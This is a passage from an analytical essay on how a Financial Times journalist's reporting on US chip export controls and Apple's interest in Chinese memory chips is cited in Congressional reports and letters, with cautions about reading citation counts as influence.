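| Sánchez letter | 11 September 2025 | 0 of 6 | None |
| Senators' letter to Apple | 29 July 2026 | 0 of 7 | None by name, though it cites the FT |

The note in the research report that depends most on his reporting cites only his story of 28 July 2025. It supports the statement that BIS "reportedly withheld export control actions against China" during the tariff talks. The word "reportedly" shows members of Congress that the claim comes from the press.

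The note on the 15% deal cites both stories by Sevastopulo and Acton and a CNBC article about AMD. The researchers dropped "reportedly" here, presumably because Trump had described the deal himself by then. The remaining note cites a story that Sevastopulo published under his name alone on 10 August, the same day as the 15% scoop. It supports part of a sentence saying that China was pressing the US to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. The Congressional Research Service took the rest from the Wall Street Journal and the research firm SemiAnalysis.

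Sevastopulo has four separate stories in the report's notes, more than any other journalist. Karen Freifeld of Reuters is next with three. But all four appeared within two weeks, and the researchers updated the report less than six weeks later. An update in June 2025 would have included none of them, so his high count partly reflects when the report was updated.

The letters that do not name him cite other sources. Shaheen wrote hers the day after his story about the freeze, but its only note cites a report by her committee's Democrats. Sánchez and her colleagues quoted Trump from CNN and cited the FT once, for another reporter's article about extending the idea to more industries.

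A search for Sevastopulo's name on the preprint server arXiv returns five papers, including *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for using mobile networks against chip smuggling. Its account of the smuggling does not name him. The five papers count as citing his reporting only if their reference lists turn out to include his stories.

The sample also leaves out the yearly reports of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which would be the most useful addition. For the commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the commissioners heard 50 witnesses at six hearings and received classified briefings. They can check a newspaper story in ways most readers can't, so a note naming Sevastopulo there might count for more than one in a letter. But they might also have cited him only because they needed a public source.

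### One story from publication to response

On 26 June 2026 the FT published a story by Sevastopulo and Acton about Apple's wish to buy memory chips from blacklisted Chinese companies. *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026) recounted the story, which cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Apple was lobbying the administration for clearance to buy from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Apple had just raised MacBook and iPad prices, blaming the cost of memory, which was scarce because of demand from the AI industry.

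The Pentagon lists CXMT as a Chinese military company, but the listing does not stop Apple from buying its chips. Apple was concerned about the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names companies that American firms need a licence to supply. *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple wanted an assurance that the department would not add CXMT to the list.

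Readers soon drew opposite conclusions from the story. Qi's article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times presented it as proof that American blacklists hurt American companies. On 14 July John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that they were "alarmed that Apple and other U.S. tech companies" wanted memory from Chinese manufacturers, some with military ties. The letter's first note cites Sevastopulo and Acton for that statement.

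However, the letter cites Bloomberg for Apple's lobbying and the website Tom's Hardware for similar plans at Dell and HP. It also misdates the Bloomberg article to 1 June instead of 1 July, so anyone who relied on the notes alone would conclude that Bloomberg had the news more than three weeks before the FT.

According to the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar and Whitesides asked for BIS to tighten its restrictions on another memory maker, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), and to speed up a review that could put CXMT on the Entity List. They also asked for a ban on American purchases of memory from either company for uses such as AI systems, data centres and critical infrastructure. Finally, they wanted the administration to work with allies to keep both companies out of allied supply chains.

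On 14 August, Lutnick told the Wall Street Journal that the administration was "not in favor" of Apple's plan and that he had told Apple so "plainly". But as Stanciuc pointed out, he had no rule he could use to stop it. Apple would need a licence to share product information with CXMT or YMTC for a customised chip, but it could buy their standard chips without one. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said the company does not customise memory very much. Later that month CXMT sued the Pentagon to be removed from the military list, according to AppleInsider's *Potential Apple RAM supplier CXMT sues feds* (2026).

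Seven weeks after the story, the people who wrote the letter had a public statement supporting them but none of the rules they had asked for. Even the statement is hard to trace to the FT, since Lutnick made it in answer to a question from the Wall Street Journal. By then the seven senators had written to Apple, and the Journal had reported that Apple was testing CXMT chips across its product lines, according to Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026).

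### Citation, prompting and influence

There is good evidence that people in Congress use Sevastopulo's stories as a source of fact. Two documents cite him by name, and at least one of the facts, the freeze on export controls, rested on his reporting alone. A citation shows that someone drafting a policy document thought the story reliable enough to use, but it does not prove that the story is true.

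It is harder to show that a story made someone write a letter. The best case is the Apple story, which probably helped prompt Moolenaar and Whitesides, who wrote within three weeks and cited it for their main complaint. But Moolenaar was already worried about CXMT. When the Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that the company was still not on the Entity List, it cited a letter he had sent to Lutnick's predecessor in December 2024. The Apple story gave him a reason to raise the matter again, with a famous American company involved.

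Six senators wrote to Trump about the 15% deal five days after the scoop, but their letter cites his own statement of 11 August, according to Senator Warner's office (2025). They asked who had negotiated the rate, which companies might be eligible in future and what the fees would pay for, and requested answers by 22 August, according to MeriTalk. The FT's story may have led reporters to ask Trump about the deal, and his answer gave the senators their evidence. However, other news organisations had the same news within a day, so the senators would very likely have written much the same letter if the FT had held its story back.

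Sometimes a committee sends a letter before the story about it appears. In January 2024, Sevastopulo (2024) reported in *U.S. House China Panel Calls Intel, Nvidia and Micron Heads to Testify* that the House select committee had summoned three chief executives. The committee had already sent its letters that week. A researcher who only matched stories with letters from the same week could wrongly conclude that his story had prompted the letters.

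None of the five documents shows that a story changed a decision. The research report comes closest, using the 15% deal to set out choices for Congress. Members could forbid the government to take a share of revenue in return for licences, or change the law so that BIS may charge fees. Both options depend on knowing that the deal existed, but the reporting does not imply either of them. The administration later asked for 25% on a better chip.

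The senators reminded Apple that in 2022 it had considered using YMTC's chips in the iPhone and backed away after lawmakers objected. In August 2026 Apple had not backed away, and Khan said the company had "to look at all options".

Notes are also a poor place to look for this kind of influence, because an official who cancels a meeting after reading an FT story leaves no citation. The lack of evidence in the documents therefore doesn't show that the stories had no effect.

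### How a count can mislead

Sevastopulo wrote three of the five cited stories with Acton. If each reporter gets half the credit for a joint story, his total falls from five to three and a half. The note on the 15% deal also counts once, although it cites two stories. One of these, on the first licences, is used mainly to show that BIS approved the sales in August.

Policy staff read and trust the FT, which accounts for some of the citations. The same story in a small trade publication would probably have attracted fewer. Sevastopulo also didn't write every FT story on chips that policy documents cite. A letter to Lutnick about H200 sales, for example, cites a report by Zijing Wu and Eleanor Olcott that smugglers had moved $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China.

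Other citation habits make the count too low. The senators who wrote to Apple cited an FT story of 8 July without naming its reporters, so it may or may not be his. They also cited CNBC and 9to5Mac articles that repeated FT reporting. Many notes in Allen (2025), testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, give only a web address, so a search for a reporter's name would miss any story cited that way.

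When a Congressional Research Service legal note (2026) discusses the decision to allow H200 sales, it links to a Reuters article whose headline attributes the news to Semafor. Someone counting citations would therefore credit Reuters, although Semafor broke the story. Sevastopulo's scoops must lose some credit in the same way, since Reuters and Bloomberg follow up many of them and their articles are often free to read.

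### Invitations to policy meetings

The Aspen Security Forum and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also list him as a speaker, as does the McCain Institute for its Sedona Forum, which brings politicians, activists and experts to Arizona each spring. The 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego has a page about him that names no event.

These listings are weaker evidence than a citation. They have similar biographies and give no date or session, so it is unclear whether he offered his own analysis or, as journalists often do at such events, questioned an official on stage. The variety of hosts is slightly stronger evidence, because a business lobby and a security conference want different things from China policy and both thought he was worth inviting. The invitations are also useful to him, because the people who attend these meetings are the kind who become his sources.
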